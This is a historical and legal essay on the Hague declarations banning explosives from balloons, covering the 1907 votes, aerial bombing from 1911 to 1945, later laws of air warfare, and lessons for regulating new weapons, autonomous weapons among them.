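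### Leaders and laggards in aviation

The Lieber Institute describes a division between France, Germany and Russia, which were developing air forces, and Britain and the United States, which had almost none. This division explains the votes of the two leading countries well. France and Germany were the only great powers with working military airships in August 1907, and both voted no. Britain, the United States and Austria-Hungary had no such airships to give up and voted yes.

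Britain refused to sign the 1899 ban, but in 1907 it wanted a longer one than Belgium had asked for. In between, airships had begun to threaten the protection that Britain got from the sea and its navy. Royse notes that fear of an "air peril" was already well developed in England by June 1907, and he cites the American lawyer Arthur Kuhn's view that Britain wanted the ban because its fleet could do nothing against aircraft.

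The danger to London was not immediate. The city is about 90 miles from Calais, so *La Patrie* would have needed more than six hours in still air to fly there and back, and even a moderate headwind would have made the return much slower. The airship also belonged to France, with which Britain was by then on good terms. German airships had much farther to fly. But designers were improving airships every year, and a ban would have protected London during the years in which they came within range.

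Kuhn's *The Beginnings of an Aërial Law* (1910) reports that German writers confidently attributed the British position to fear for London. One of them, Hilty, thought the original ban had been proposed to protect the city. Russia had proposed that ban, and Kuhn replied that Britain had never ratified it. Hilty was wrong about 1899, but the suspicion of self-interest is reasonable for 1907. It also fits Britain's view of submarines, which the Admiralty had wanted to outlaw in 1899 because they helped weaker navies. But the British position also matched the Liberal government's general effort to restrain armaments, so it may have been sincere as well as self-interested.

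Russia fits this explanation less well. It had proposed the 1899 ban and held out for a ten-year term when the others wanted five. In 1907 it was far behind France and had no working military airship, yet it voted against renewing the ban. It may have expected to catch up, since it was rebuilding its forces after its defeat by Japan, and its ally France made the best airships in the world and was willing to sell them. The alliance may also have made Russia reluctant to vote for a ban that France opposed. Royse cites no Russian document that settles the matter.

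Russia still wanted some limits. It had asked for a permanent rule to protect undefended places, and the French amendment to Article 25 gave it most of what it wanted. But it no longer wished to protect soldiers from bombs, and it no longer made Colonel Gilinsky's old argument that existing weapons were sufficient.

The smaller opponents had little or no aviation to defend, except Spain, which had an experimental airship. Two of them probably followed a great power. Russian diplomats represented Montenegro at the conference, so its vote was in effect a second Russian one. Romania, which had a secret alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary, attached the same condition as Germany in the subcommission and then joined Germany in voting no. Argentina and Persia voted against the declaration twice but still signed it, and neither Hull nor Higgins explains why.

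Italy's conduct is also hard to explain. It was building an airship and had proposed making bombing from airships lawful, but it voted for the ban in August and then did not sign it. By October it knew that France and Germany would stay out, so it may have reached the same conclusion as Japan.

### The demand for unanimity

The conference adopted the declaration over eight votes against, so it did not need every vote, but some governments made their own support depend on unanimity. Germany and Romania would vote yes only if everyone else did, and they voted no when France and Russia refused. Japan abstained because the great powers were divided.

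If all three meant what they said, the ban lost the support of three more states, including two great powers, because France and Russia refused it. Hull thought French opposition probably caused Germany's vote against the ban. If Meurer was right about German intentions, France merely gave Germany an excuse. Germany's outright vote against the declaration slightly favours Meurer, since a government whose only objection was the lack of unanimity could have abstained, as Japan did.

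The general participation clause gave even a sincere government a reason to insist on unanimity. If Germany had signed without France and Russia, the ban would not have applied to a war with either of them. In a war with Britain alone, Germany would have been forbidden to bomb London, which it could not otherwise reach because of the Royal Navy, until an outside power such as France joined in. Signing would therefore have restricted Germany in the war where airships might help it most, without protecting it from either neighbour.

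### Did the five-year limit doom the ban?

The ban's time limit made it easy to end. France only had to decline to sign a new agreement, whereas leaving a permanent ban would have required it to announce a withdrawal. It could decline and still present itself as the defender of undefended towns.

The declarations on gas and bullets had no expiry date, and no state had withdrawn from either by 1907. This suggests that the balloon ban's expiry date mattered a good deal, but the comparison is imperfect. Governments had little reason to withdraw from the other two declarations, because nobody had a lethal gas shell ready in 1907 and most armies did not want expanding bullets. France, however, already had a military airship, *La Patrie*, which gave it more reason to let the balloon ban lapse.

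A permanent ban might also have lacked the support of the states it most needed. France and Britain had both preferred the five-year limit in 1899, and Britain refused to sign even the temporary ban. If France had refused as well, Germany would probably have done the same, and the rule would have failed in 1899 rather than 1907. The limit was therefore most likely necessary to get France and Germany to accept any ban.

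Those who accepted the five-year ban gave up nothing while it lasted, because for almost all of that time no army had an airship fit to drop bombs on an enemy. Gilinsky's ten-year term would have had more effect. Counted from the first ratifications, it would have run until September 1910, so the delegates of 1907 would have been discussing whether to extend a rule that still bound France. But it would still have expired about a year before an aeroplane first dropped bombs in war.

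Fry's amendment corrected the fault that had let the first ban lapse between conferences. The new ban would remain in force until the Third Conference ended, however late it met, so the delegates could renew it before it expired. But it bound only the states that joined. The rest had been free to bomb from the air since 1905, and no state was under any such ban for more than four years, because the first governments did not ratify the new declaration until 27 November 1909.

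## Aerial bombing after 1907 and the fate of the renewed ban

In July 1909, four months before the first governments ratified the renewed declaration, Louis Blériot flew an aeroplane across the English Channel. The delegates of 1907 had argued mainly about airships, but armies soon bought many more aeroplanes than airships. *Episodes in the history of bombing* (2012), on the blog Geographical Imaginations, lists 36 flying machines for France and five for Germany in 1910. By August 1914 France had 165 military aircraft, Germany 232 and Russia 263, and none of the three had signed the declaration.

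### The Michelin prizes

In August 1911, when nobody knew whether an aeroplane could hit a target with a bomb, the French tyre manufacturers André and Édouard Michelin offered prizes to find out. According to CESA's *31 décembre 1908, Wilbur Wright remporte le prix Michelin* (2025), a French military history note, the brothers wanted to establish whether aeroplanes were useful only for scouting or could soon destroy arsenals, supply centres and powder magazines.

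Under the rules, according to an October 1911 newspaper report in Papers Past, each pilot had to carry at least five projectiles of 44 pounds or more and drop them one at a time on a circle 10 metres across. In a second test, pilots had to hit a strip 100 metres long and 10 metres wide from 3,280 feet.

An American officer, Lieutenant Riley Scott, won the first contest in August 1912 with a bombsight of his own design. From 200 metres he put 12 of his 15 bombs inside a circle. Geographical Imaginations gives the circle's diameter as 20 metres, twice the figure in the newspaper report. A bomb takes about 6.4 seconds to fall from that height, and an aeroplane flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers 107 metres in that time. If the bomb-aimer misjudges the speed by 5 per cent, the bomb lands about 5 metres off, still inside Scott's circle. From 1,000 metres the same error puts it 12 metres off,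 outside the circle. Scott's score is a poor guide to bombing in war, because troops on the ground could easily hit an aeroplane at 200 metres.

The contest was legal because France was not bound by the ban, which applied only in war anyway. Germany held its own bombing competition that same month. The Michelins later demanded 5,000 military aeroplanes for France. CESA links their campaign to a belief that France, which had neither Britain's navy nor Germany's manpower, could become a great power in the air instead. That belief may also help explain why France refused the ban in 1907, though the campaign came four years later.

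### The jurists' resolution of 1911

International lawyers were also giving up on a complete ban. In April 1911 the Institute of International Law, a private association of jurists, met in Madrid to discuss aircraft. Paul Fauchille, one of the two men who prepared the discussion, had told a Paris newspaper in 1903 that balloons could lawfully drop projectiles. The Institute's *Le régime juridique des aérostats* (1911) allowed air warfare only if it put peaceful people and their property in no greater danger than war on land or at sea.

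The resolution bound no government, and its condition was hard to apply to the attacks that mattered most. If an army is already shelling a town, a commander can compare the danger from his guns with the danger from his aircraft, but a city 200 miles behind the front is in no danger from guns. The jurists did not say whether to compare a raid with the other risks to that particular city, which would prohibit almost any raid on it, or with the shelling of besieged towns in general, which would permit a great deal of bombing.

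### The first bombs from an aeroplane

Italy declared war on the Ottoman Empire on 29 September 1911 to take Libya, and sent nine aeroplanes and eleven pilots with its army. At first the pilots scouted and corrected the aim of naval guns. On 1 November Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti took off with four small bombs, three in a padded leather case and one in his jacket pocket.

In a letter to his father, printed in Geographical Imaginations, Gavotti said each bomb weighed about a kilogram and a half. Over the oasis of Ain Zara, he steered with one hand, pulled out the safety pin and threw the first bomb clear of the wing. He saw a small dark cloud rise in the middle of the camp. The next two bombs were less successful, and he kept the last for another oasis nearer Tripoli. *Italy and Turkey*, a press cable in Papers Past, reported that all four bombs landed in the camp at Ain Zara and that horses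 and soldiers stampeded. But Zenko (2011), in *Airpower Turns 100*, writes that most of the bombs exploded in open desert and that others hit noncombatants.

The Ottoman government complained that Italian aircraft had bombed a military hospital, in violation of the Geneva Convention. In the House of Commons on 23 November, Mark Sykes asked whether Italy and Turkey were parties to the 1907 declaration. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, answered that Turkey had signed it but Italy had not (Hansard, 1911). The UK Treaty Series record shows that Turkey never ratified it, so neither side was bound.

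A permanent ban in 1899 would not have changed this. Italy had ratified the first declaration, but Turkey had only signed it. The rule against bombarding undefended towns did not protect Gavotti's target either, because he was attacking a military camp.

The campaign did little damage. Italian pilots flew 712 sorties and dropped a few hundred bombs during the war. The British War Office estimated that bombing killed 26 people on the Turkish side and wounded 70 between March and June 1912. The Italian General Staff claimed a "wonderful moral effect upon the Arabs", but a *Times* reporter with the army thought people had overrated the prospects of bombing. Pilots increasingly dropped leaflets instead as the war went on. Zenko credits Italy's victory mainly to its 100,000 well-equipped troops. Italy started bombing from aeroplanes before it could gain much military benefit from it.

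### Suttner's protest

The most forceful protest came from Bertha von Suttner, an Austrian novelist and peace campaigner who had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1905. In her pamphlet *Die Barbarisierung der Luft* ("The Barbarisation of the Air"), written in May 1912, she recalled that inventors had once asked the peace movement for money, promising that flight would make borders meaningless and bring nations together. The movement had none, so the inventors had to rely on the war ministries.

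Suttner also mocked the officers who had assured civilians that airships would only scout. They had said that hitting a target from a balloon was harder than spitting on a coin from a sixth-floor balcony. She compared a future war to a chess game with all the old rules and a new one that lets either player drop something on the board and knock over every piece. By the time she wrote, national funds for military aviation had raised more than three million francs in France and more than two million marks in Germany.

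She asked the powers to renew the 1899 ban without waiting for the next Hague conference. She argued that states could ban aerial bombing because they had already banned poisoned wells and dum-dum bullets. She wrongly believed that nobody had ratified the 1907 renewal, when Britain, the United States and 11 other states had. The obstacle was that France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not want to join them, and she had no proposal for changing their minds.

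Suttner reprinted a British appeal signed by 300 people, including Thomas Hardy, Arthur Conan Doyle and ten bishops. The signatories argued that states had never had a realistic chance to give up their weapons on land and at sea, but that they could "now" give up weapons in the air, before anyone had tested them and before large interests had grown up around them. This is probably the clearest argument from the period for banning a weapon in advance. But by the time Suttner published it, Italian pilots had been dropping bombs for six months, and several governments were paying for air forces.

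### Why the declaration never applied in the First World War

By August 1914, 17 states, including Britain and Belgium, had ratified the renewed declaration or joined it later. Germany had never signed it, and Austria-Hungary, Turkey and Bulgaria had signed without ratifying. All the contracting powers that entered the war fought on the same side, so the ban never applied between enemies and the general participation clause made no difference.

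Governments argued instead about Article 25 of the land-war regulations, which prohibited bombarding undefended towns "by any means whatsoever". The Germans maintained that London was defended because it had guns, troops and military stores. The British replied that it was a city full of civilians. Both descriptions were accurate, and the delegates of 1907 had not defined "undefended".

A town without anti-aircraft guns could claim the protection of Article 25 but could not stop an attack. Installing guns made it safer from low-flying aircraft but gave the enemy a legal argument for bombing it. At night, an airship crew often could not tell whether the town below had guns until someone fired at them.

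The attackers also defended their raids by citing the target or an earlier enemy action. French aircraft bombed Ludwigshafen in May 1915, and France justified the danger to workers and other civilians by saying that the factories there made the gas Germany had begun to use at the front. In June 1916 French aircraft hit a circus tent in Karlsruhe and killed about 120 people, 71 of them children. France called the attack a reprisal for raids on its own towns.

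The ICRC's *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury* treats such excuses as a sign that the moral principles of peacetime survived. The excuses do show that governments cared what neutral countries and their own citizens thought, but a government can give a reason for every raid without bombing any less.

The same article gives better evidence of restraint in the use of incendiary bullets, which the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration prohibited. Pilots needed these bullets to set observation balloons on fire. German pilots carried written orders to use them only against balloons, and British and French pilots asked for similar papers because they feared execution if they were captured with the bullets. Violations were easier to identify than under the rule against bombing undefended cities, because an enemy could recognize a banned bullet on sight, while governments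 could argue for years over whether a city was defended.

### The German raids on Britain

The raids that British governments had feared since 1907 began on 19 January 1915. Two German airships set out for the Humber, but the wind carried them south to Norfolk, where they bombed Great Yarmouth, King's Lynn and several villages and killed four people. The Kaiser had at first forbidden attacks on London, but he relaxed the ban in stages and by the summer allowed airships to bomb the whole city except palaces and historic buildings.

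Aeroplanes took over most of the work in 1917. On 13 June that year, 14 Gotha bombers attacked London in daylight and killed 162 people, including 18 children at a school in Poplar. The usual British figures for the whole war are these:

| | Raids | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airships | 51 | 557 | 1,358 |
| Aeroplanes | 52 | 857 | 2,058 |
| Total | 103 | 1,414 | 3,416 |

The average raid killed about 14 people, and most of the dead were civilians. In Paris, 24 aeroplane raids and three airship attacks killed about 250.

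Captain Crozier argued in 1899 that steerable aircraft might spare people away from the battlefield. Aircraft did attack troops, batteries and railways near the front, but Germany also used them to bomb London, which its army and surface fleet could not reach. Better machines made these raids deadlier, and aeroplane raids on Britain killed about 50% more people on average than airship raids.

### The Hague air rules of 1923

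At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the powers appointed a commission of jurists to revise the laws of war for new weapons. It met at The Hague and finished a draft code for air warfare in February 1923. The draft prohibited bombing meant to terrorise civilians, to destroy non-military private property, or to injure noncombatants. It allowed bombing only against listed military objectives: troops, military works and depots, arms factories, and transport lines in military use. A crew that could not hit such a target without bombing civilians indiscriminately had to leave it alone.

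The commission accepted aerial bombing as a normal part of war, so it took very little from the 1899 declaration. But it shared Crozier's original objection to bombs that fell on whatever happened to be below. It adopted the approach of the 1907 naval convention, which had allowed fleets to destroy depots and workshops in undefended ports. Whether a building was a lawful target now depended on its purpose rather than on whether the town around it was defended. This settled whether a rifle factory in an undefended town could be attacked, which Article 25 had left open.

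No government ratified the rules, but diplomats and lawyers kept using them. The League of Nations drew on them when it condemned the bombing of towns in Spain and China in the 1930s. Bombing in the Second World War killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. In 1963 a Tokyo court relied on the rules when it found the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki unlawful.

### The bomber proposals of 1932–34

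At the League's disarmament conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, President Herbert Hoover proposed abolishing all bombing aircraft and prohibiting bombing from the air. His plan would have revived the complete ban of 1899 and also limited ownership of the weapon, which the earlier ban had not done.

Abolishing bombers raised a problem that nobody had faced in 1899, when there were no airliners. A country could scrap its bombers, keep a large fleet of passenger aircraft and fit them with bomb racks when war came. To prevent this, states would also have had to put civil aviation under international control, and they could not agree on how.

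Britain supported a ban on bombing but wanted an exception for "police purposes in certain outlying regions", meaning the use of aircraft against rebellious tribes in places such as Iraq and the Indian frontier. General Ardagh had defended the dum-dum bullet in 1899 by drawing a similar distinction between European and colonial enemies. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the talks broke down the following year without a treaty.

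### Additional Protocol I of 1977

In 1977, states adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which finally set detailed rules for bombing targets on land. More than 170 states have joined, though the United States has signed without ratifying. The parties may attack only military objectives. They may not treat a city that contains several separate military objectives as a single target, and they must call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

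The protocol does not revive the ban of 1899, but Article 59 repeats the French amendment of 1907 almost word for word, prohibiting attacks "by any means whatsoever" on non-defended localities. But the protocol defines such a locality as a place near the fighting that is open to occupation by the enemy, with all combatants and mobile weapons gone. A city far behind the front cannot qualify, but its civilians no longer need that status, because the rules on military objectives protect them whether or not the city has guns.

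### A treaty still in force

The 1907 declaration was to last until the end of the Third Peace Conference. The First World War broke out before that conference could meet, and governments never called it afterwards. The declaration therefore has no end date, and lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* describes it as still formally in force.

States have continued to join the declaration. Ethiopia did so on 2 August 1935, two months before Italy invaded it, but the declaration did not bind Italy, which had never signed it. Fiji accepted the declaration in 1973 and Madagascar in 2009. Fiji and Madagascar may only have been putting their old treaties in order, since neither had any obvious reason to fear bombing from balloons.

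The United States ratified the ban in 1909, but in its 1940 field manual the US Army called it "of comparatively slight value", because Britain was the only other great power to have ratified it and Article 25 already achieved most of its purpose. The Army also said the ban did not restrict modern aircraft attacking armed forces or defended places. This contradicts the ban's text, which covers bombs dropped on any target.

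In May 1942 the War Department announced in a circular that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". This was correct for that war, because Germany, Italy and Japan were not parties. An army textbook stated the next year that the United States had "expressly denounced" the declaration. But a party can withdraw only by giving the Dutch government a year's written notice, which the United States has never given.

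Both sides in that war used drifting balloons, the weapon the delegates of 1899 knew best. Britain sent balloons trailing wires over Germany to short-circuit power lines, and the Lieber Institute reports that one attack in 1942 caused more than $4 million of damage. Over half of them carried incendiaries. Some drifted into neutral countries, where one caused a train collision in Sweden, and one blew back and cut off the power in Ipswich. From November 1944 Japan released about 9,000 balloons carrying bombs towards North America. Most never arrived, and the only people killed were a pregnant woman and five children, who died when one bomb exploded in Oregon.

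### Ukraine's balloons and the case for withdrawal

In 2025 Ukraine used armed balloons to attack Russian oil refineries and other targets in Moscow and Ryazan. The balloons cannot be steered, but they carry satellite positioning equipment that should let an operator release a bomb over a chosen point. That December, balloons carried attack drones as far as Moscow. The balloons are cheap, fly very high and are hard to detect. Neither Russia nor Ukraine is a party to the declaration, so it does not apply to their war.

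Colonel Ted Richard, a lawyer for the US Space Operations Command, argued in April 2026 that these attacks had made the old treaty a practical problem for the United States. His article for the Lieber Institute has four main steps:

1. The United States and China both ratified the declaration, and neither has withdrawn. It could therefore bind them in a war with each other if no state outside the treaty joined in.
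2. The Pentagon's law of war manual lists the declaration among documents of mainly historical value, but states do not end a treaty merely by ignoring it for a century.
3. China's Communist government decides case by case whether to honour treaties made before it took power. It could leave its position unclear, then accuse the United States of breaking the law if American forces used armed balloons.
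4. The treaty has almost no practical use, and withdrawal would let the United States adopt a promising weapon without that risk.

The first step describes an unlikely war. Japan never signed the declaration, so if it fought beside the United States against China, the general participation clause would release the United States and China at once. But the American military could hardly plan on using balloons only in a war that Japan joined, so a weaker form of Richard's point still holds.

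A more serious difficulty is that the declaration also covers "other new methods of a similar nature", which in 1907 included aeroplanes. If it bound the United States in a war with China, American bombers could not drop anything. Richard writes as if it covered only balloons. Either the declaration is a far greater problem than he suggests, or governments no longer take it seriously enough for it to be one.

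The American invasion of Panama in December 1989 supports the second possibility. Both countries had ratified the declaration by 1911, no other state joined the fighting, and American F-117s dropped bombs beside a Panamanian barracks. If the declaration still covers aeroplanes, this contradicts Richard's statement that its terms have never been operative. Many governments condemned the invasion, but they seem not to have cited the balloon declaration, so China would find it hard to shame the United States over it.

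Giving notice of withdrawal would also draw attention to a forgotten treaty, and rivals could present the United States as leaving a humanitarian agreement in order to bomb from balloons. The United States would gain less freedom than Richard implies, because the general law of war would still prohibit balloons that cannot be aimed at a military target. A positioning device can release a bomb at the right moment, but it cannot bring the balloon over the target if the wind blows the other way. A balloon that launches a guided drone is more likely to meet that standard, so Richard's advice makes the most sense for weapons of this kind.

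## What the cases show about banning weapons in advance

The First Conference considered eleven main proposals on armaments and turned three into treaties. The expected-value entries in this table are a rough reading of the debates, because delegates often disagreed about a weapon's value.

| Proposal | Technology in 1899 | Expected military value | Who would gain from a ban | Length | Outcome | Later importance |
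|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on forces and budgets | Existing forces | High | Russia | 3 to 5 years | Failed | Arms race went on |
| Naval guns and armour | Improving | High | Poorer navies | 3 or 5 years | Failed | High |
| New powders and explosives | Improving | High | Russia | Not fixed | Failed | High |
| New field guns | Quick-firers spreading | High | Russia | Not fixed | Failed | Very high |
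| New rifles | Improving | High | Poorer armies | 5 years | Failed | Moderate |
| Automatic rifles | Invented, not adopted | Promising | Poorer armies | Not fixed | Failed | Slight until the 1930s |
| Submarines | Short-range boats | Coastal defence | Britain | No end date | Failed | Very high |
| Rams | On most battleships | Disputed | Hardly anyone | No end date | Failed | Slight |
| Gas shells | None in use | Unknown | No obvious state | No end date | Adopted | High in 1915–18 |
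| Expanding bullets | In British use | High in colonial wars | Britain's rivals | No end date | Adopted | Slight in war |
| Bombs from balloons | Drifting balloons, early airships | Low for the present | States behind in flight | 5 years | Adopted, lapsed in 1905 | Very high |

Submarines and aircraft became far more important than most delegates expected, and the ram became much less important. Any explanation of the votes therefore has to start from what governments believed in 1899 rather than how the weapons later performed.

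### Royse's rule

In *Aerial Bombardment*, Royse generalized his explanation of the balloon ban. He thought states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

Much of the record fits Royse's rule. In 1899 no army had a gas shell or an airship that could carry bombs to a target, and the conference banned both methods. Every great power except Russia wanted to remain free to adopt stronger explosives and automatic rifles. The balloon ban comes close to an experiment, because governments voted on nearly the same rule twice, eight years apart. France, Germany and Russia accepted it before airships worked well and refused it afterwards. But Royse built his rule on this case, so it is not an independent test of the rule.

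Nuclear weapons are a better test, since Royse wrote in 1928, before they existed. Watts (2015) points out in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* that the states that own them have never accepted a specific rule against using them in war, despite the harm they do to civilians. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

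Military value explains less well why armies have mostly given up expanding bullets. The American defence analysts Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, note that these bullets stop a person more reliably than ordinary ones. They also doubt that gas is useless, because soldiers in masks see, breathe and shoot less well, so even the threat of gas slows an army down. During the Second World War, Britain planned to use gas on its own ports if the Germans captured them, because the dockworkers would have had no protection. Besides military value, Scharre and Lamberth therefore consider how horrible a weapon seems, how clear the rule is, whether states can obey it in wartime and check on each other, and how many states have to agree.

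A defender of Royse could reply that a bullet's extra stopping power seldom decides a battle, so armies lost little by giving it up. That is probably true, but the reply shows how easily one can defend the rule against a counterexample. If we judge a weapon's effectiveness by whether states kept it, no case can ever count against him. The ram had sunk few enemy ships since Lissa, which suggests that states should have found it easy to ban, but navies were still building battleships with rams, which suggests that they should have found it hard.

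### Watts's six traits

Watts, an American law professor, compared attempts to regulate weapons from the medieval crossbow to the cluster bomb, and listed six traits that affect whether states will accept limits:

- **Effectiveness.** States rarely give up a weapon that can win a war or reach enemies that nothing else can reach.
- **Novelty.** The record is mixed. Soldiers are readier to accept a weapon that descends from a familiar one.
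- **Deployment.** States find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces have bought it in quantity.
- **Medical compatibility.** States tend to keep weapons whose wounds field hospitals already know how to treat.
- **Disruptiveness.** Powerful states try to ban weapons that threaten their position, and usually fail.
- **Notoriety.** Public disgust makes a ban more likely.

Reach explains the 1907 vote better than general effectiveness does. Airships could not yet do much damage, but they raised the prospect of a German bomb being carried over the Royal Navy to London, which no gun could do. Notoriety fits the case of the dum-dum bullet, which had been the subject of a campaign in the German and British press.

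Deployment matches the outcomes less consistently. No army had gas shells or automatic rifles in 1899, yet the conference banned the shells and the great powers refused to ban the rifles. Watts could explain this by ancestry, since an automatic rifle was an improved version of something every soldier carried and a gas shell was not. But the submarine had no familiar ancestor either, and nine states voted to keep it, so he would have to explain that by reach or disruptiveness. The expanding bullet looks like an exception to his claim that states have seldom restricted weapons that merely cause worse but treatable wounds. He names land mines and cluster munitions as possible exceptions.

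Six traits, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and the First Conference provides only eleven cases. Because the traits have no fixed weights, one can nearly always find a trait that explains a result after the fact. Watts concedes much of this, saying that politics, timing and even personalities may outweigh anything about the weapon itself. He adds that states may refuse to ban a weapon but accept limits on how they use it, as happened with aircraft. The list is most useful as a set of questions to ask before a negotiation, when nobody knows the outcome and so nobody can fit the answers to it.

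### Complete bans and partial rules

Scharre and Lamberth argue that states keep simple, complete bans more often than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Franklin Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians, though Germany bombed Polish cities at once. Britain and Germany avoided attacking each other's cities until August 1940, when German crews lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain retaliated by bombing Berlin, and the restraint ended. Gas was easier to control because governments kept it in central stores and any use would have been an obvious breach.

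Two attempts at total bans failed, which counts against the suggestion that states might have controlled aircraft and submarines this way. The 1899 proposal would have ended all use of submarines in naval war, and the balloon declaration covered every bomb on every target. Neither failed because its terms were complicated. Clear terms may help states keep to a ban they have accepted, but they don't give states a reason to accept it. France and eight other states refused the submarine ban, and the leading air powers declined to renew the balloon declaration.

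Germany was not bound by the Hague balloon declarations when it sent airships to bomb cities, although Scharre and Lamberth also write that it did so despite the prohibitions of 1899 and 1907. Its obligation under the first declaration had expired in 1905, and it never signed the second. So we cannot tell from the raids whether a complete ban on bombing would have held in a war between states that had accepted it.

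They advise people drafting advance bans to define a weapon by its purpose, because technical details will change. The gas declaration defined the banned weapons by both a purpose ("sole object") and a technical detail ("projectiles"), and Germany found a way around each.

### Whether a failed ban helps later law

Some scholars of international relations have recently defended early bans, even those that failed. They argue that states seldom drop the subject of a weapon once they have made a rule about it, and that later negotiators build on the existing rule. In 1898, for example, British members of parliament asked whether the dum-dum bullet broke the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which covered only bullets that exploded. The Hague conference banned expanding bullets in 1899, and in 1980 states banned weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. On this view, the balloon declaration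 also helped lead to the air rules of 1923 and the protocol of 1977.

Later laws on these weapons may not have resulted from the 1899 bans. By 1919 governments had seen what gas and bombing did, and would have had reason to regulate both even if the First Conference had never met. Evidence of the bans' influence would include later drafters copying their wording, or officials saying that the bans changed their conduct. It would also help to compare a similar weapon that had no early ban, to see whether the law on it developed more slowly.

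The bullet ban meets the first two of these tests. The founders of the International Criminal Court adopted its wording almost exactly, and Sir Edmond Elles wrote in 1907 that Britain had abolished the dum-dum because of a declaration it had not signed.

The evidence is weaker for gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 repeated a prohibition from a 1922 treaty that never took effect because France did not ratify it. The 1922 drafters appealed to the "general opinion of the civilized world", which the First World War had done much to form. When the Red Cross campaigned against blinding lasers in 1994, its pamphlet compared them with the gas of 1918, not with anything the delegates had said in 1899. The 1899 declaration may still have helped people see the attack at Ypres as a crime rather than just a new way of fighting, but its influence is hard to separate from the horror of the attack itself.

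The balloon ban has the weakest claim to lasting influence. The words that survive in the 1977 protocol come from the French amendment to Article 25, which would have existed without the balloon declaration. At most, the expired ban may have led France to propose the amendment by putting bombing on the agenda.

The conference passed no resolution on submarines, yet by 1930 several naval powers had agreed in the London Naval Treaty that before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine must provide for the crew's safety. States did not agree on detailed rules for bombing until 1977. An early ban was therefore not necessary for later law, and in the case of aircraft it did not lead to detailed rules quickly. The comparison is imperfect because the submarine rules extended an old body of law on capturing merchant ships, and nothing as developed existed for the air. States also did not always follow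 either set of rules in war. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

Early rules can also pass on their faults, as Article 25 did when governments applied the undefined word "undefended" to air raids.

### The states that want a ban

Defenders of early regulation also argue that a government has a reason to support a ban on a weapon it expects to work well for its rivals. Royse's rule leaves this out. Britain wanted to outlaw submarines in 1899 and bombing from the air in 1907 because it took both seriously.

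States that had fallen behind in a weapon did not always vote to ban it. Russia was behind France in airships in 1907 and voted against the ban. Denmark and the Netherlands had no submarines in 1899, and they voted to keep the right to use them. Britain's votes on submarines and airships both concerned weapons that threatened to make its navy less useful, while small states had no such fleet to protect.

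So a state seems most likely to want a ban when the new weapon would reduce the value of what it already has. Its rivals then have the opposite interest, which may explain why such bans so often fail, as Watts found.

### Mahan and Crozier on untried weapons

Captains Mahan and Crozier were American delegates with the same sceptical instructions, and each argued that the conference knew too little about an untried weapon. Mahan concluded that the conference should not ban gas shells, while Crozier was willing to ban bombs from balloons, but only for five years.

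The difference is partly reasonable. Crozier knew that the balloons of 1899 could not hit anything, so he was uncertain only about later ones. Nobody knew how even the first gas shell would behave.

Mahan's policy of waiting for evidence avoids giving up a weapon that might prove no worse than others, or even more humane. The risk is that the evidence comes from a war. By then an army has factories and trained crews and may have used the weapon successfully, and its enemies want the same weapon. States can still ban a weapon at that stage, as many did with land mines and cluster munitions, but those bans came only after decades of casualties, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

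A temporary ban, which Crozier favored, is easier for doubtful governments to sign and obliges them to reconsider the question. But it restrains nobody unless it lasts until the weapon works. The balloon ban expired before then, and no one can know in advance how long a weapon will take to develop.

A permanent ban with a right to withdraw does not guarantee that states will stay. Duerr reports that in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and that Lithuania withdrew from the treaty banning cluster munitions. They did so because they feared Russia. But each had to defend the decision in public, which France did not have to do in 1907.

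Both captains assumed that states would decide better once they knew more. The British writer David Collingridge later described a problem with this assumption. People can control a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are plain, too many people depend on it. There may be a good moment in between, and an article on autonomous weapons published by the ICRC (2019) gives blinding lasers as an example. For almost a decade governments dismissed a ban because they thought the weapon was science fiction. Two models went on sale in early 1995, and states agreed on a ban that October, before any army had used one in battle.

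Airships reached a similar stage between 1902 and 1907, with the opposite result. Once they began to work, France wanted to keep them. By contrast, governments saw little military use for permanently blinding soldiers, and the ban on doing so still let them dazzle an enemy temporarily. Governments pay attention when a weapon is close to usable, but whether they ban it depends on how much they want it.

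### Autonomous weapons

Scharre and Lamberth consider the years around 1900 the closest historical parallel to military AI today, because states were then trying to control industrial weapons that inventors were still changing. They think a ban on all military AI would be as unworkable as a pledge of "no industrialization" would have been in the nineteenth century. But states might ban particular uses, as the delegates of 1899 tried to ban submarines without banning engines.

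Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, sees the bullet ban as a warning that law is fragile without enforcement, and considers the Chemical Weapons Convention a better model. The bullet ban is an odd example, since armies have kept it fairly well for more than a century without inspectors. It helped that soldiers could recognise a banned bullet by sight. AI weapons are harder to check, because a drone that picks its own targets may look exactly like one that a person controls, and Scharre and Lamberth point out that a government could change the software as soon as inspectors had left. They suggest, among other things, limiting features that outsiders can see, for instance by banning all small armed drones, however they choose targets. Captain Scheine's proposed limits on guns and armour also applied to visible features, but the *Dreadnought* shows how much a designer could have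 achieved without breaking them.

It may also be too late to ban autonomous weapons in advance. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that states meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The scholars who defend early regulation accept that the attempt to ban these weapons before their use has probably failed, but they still expect the work of defining the weapons to help later negotiators.

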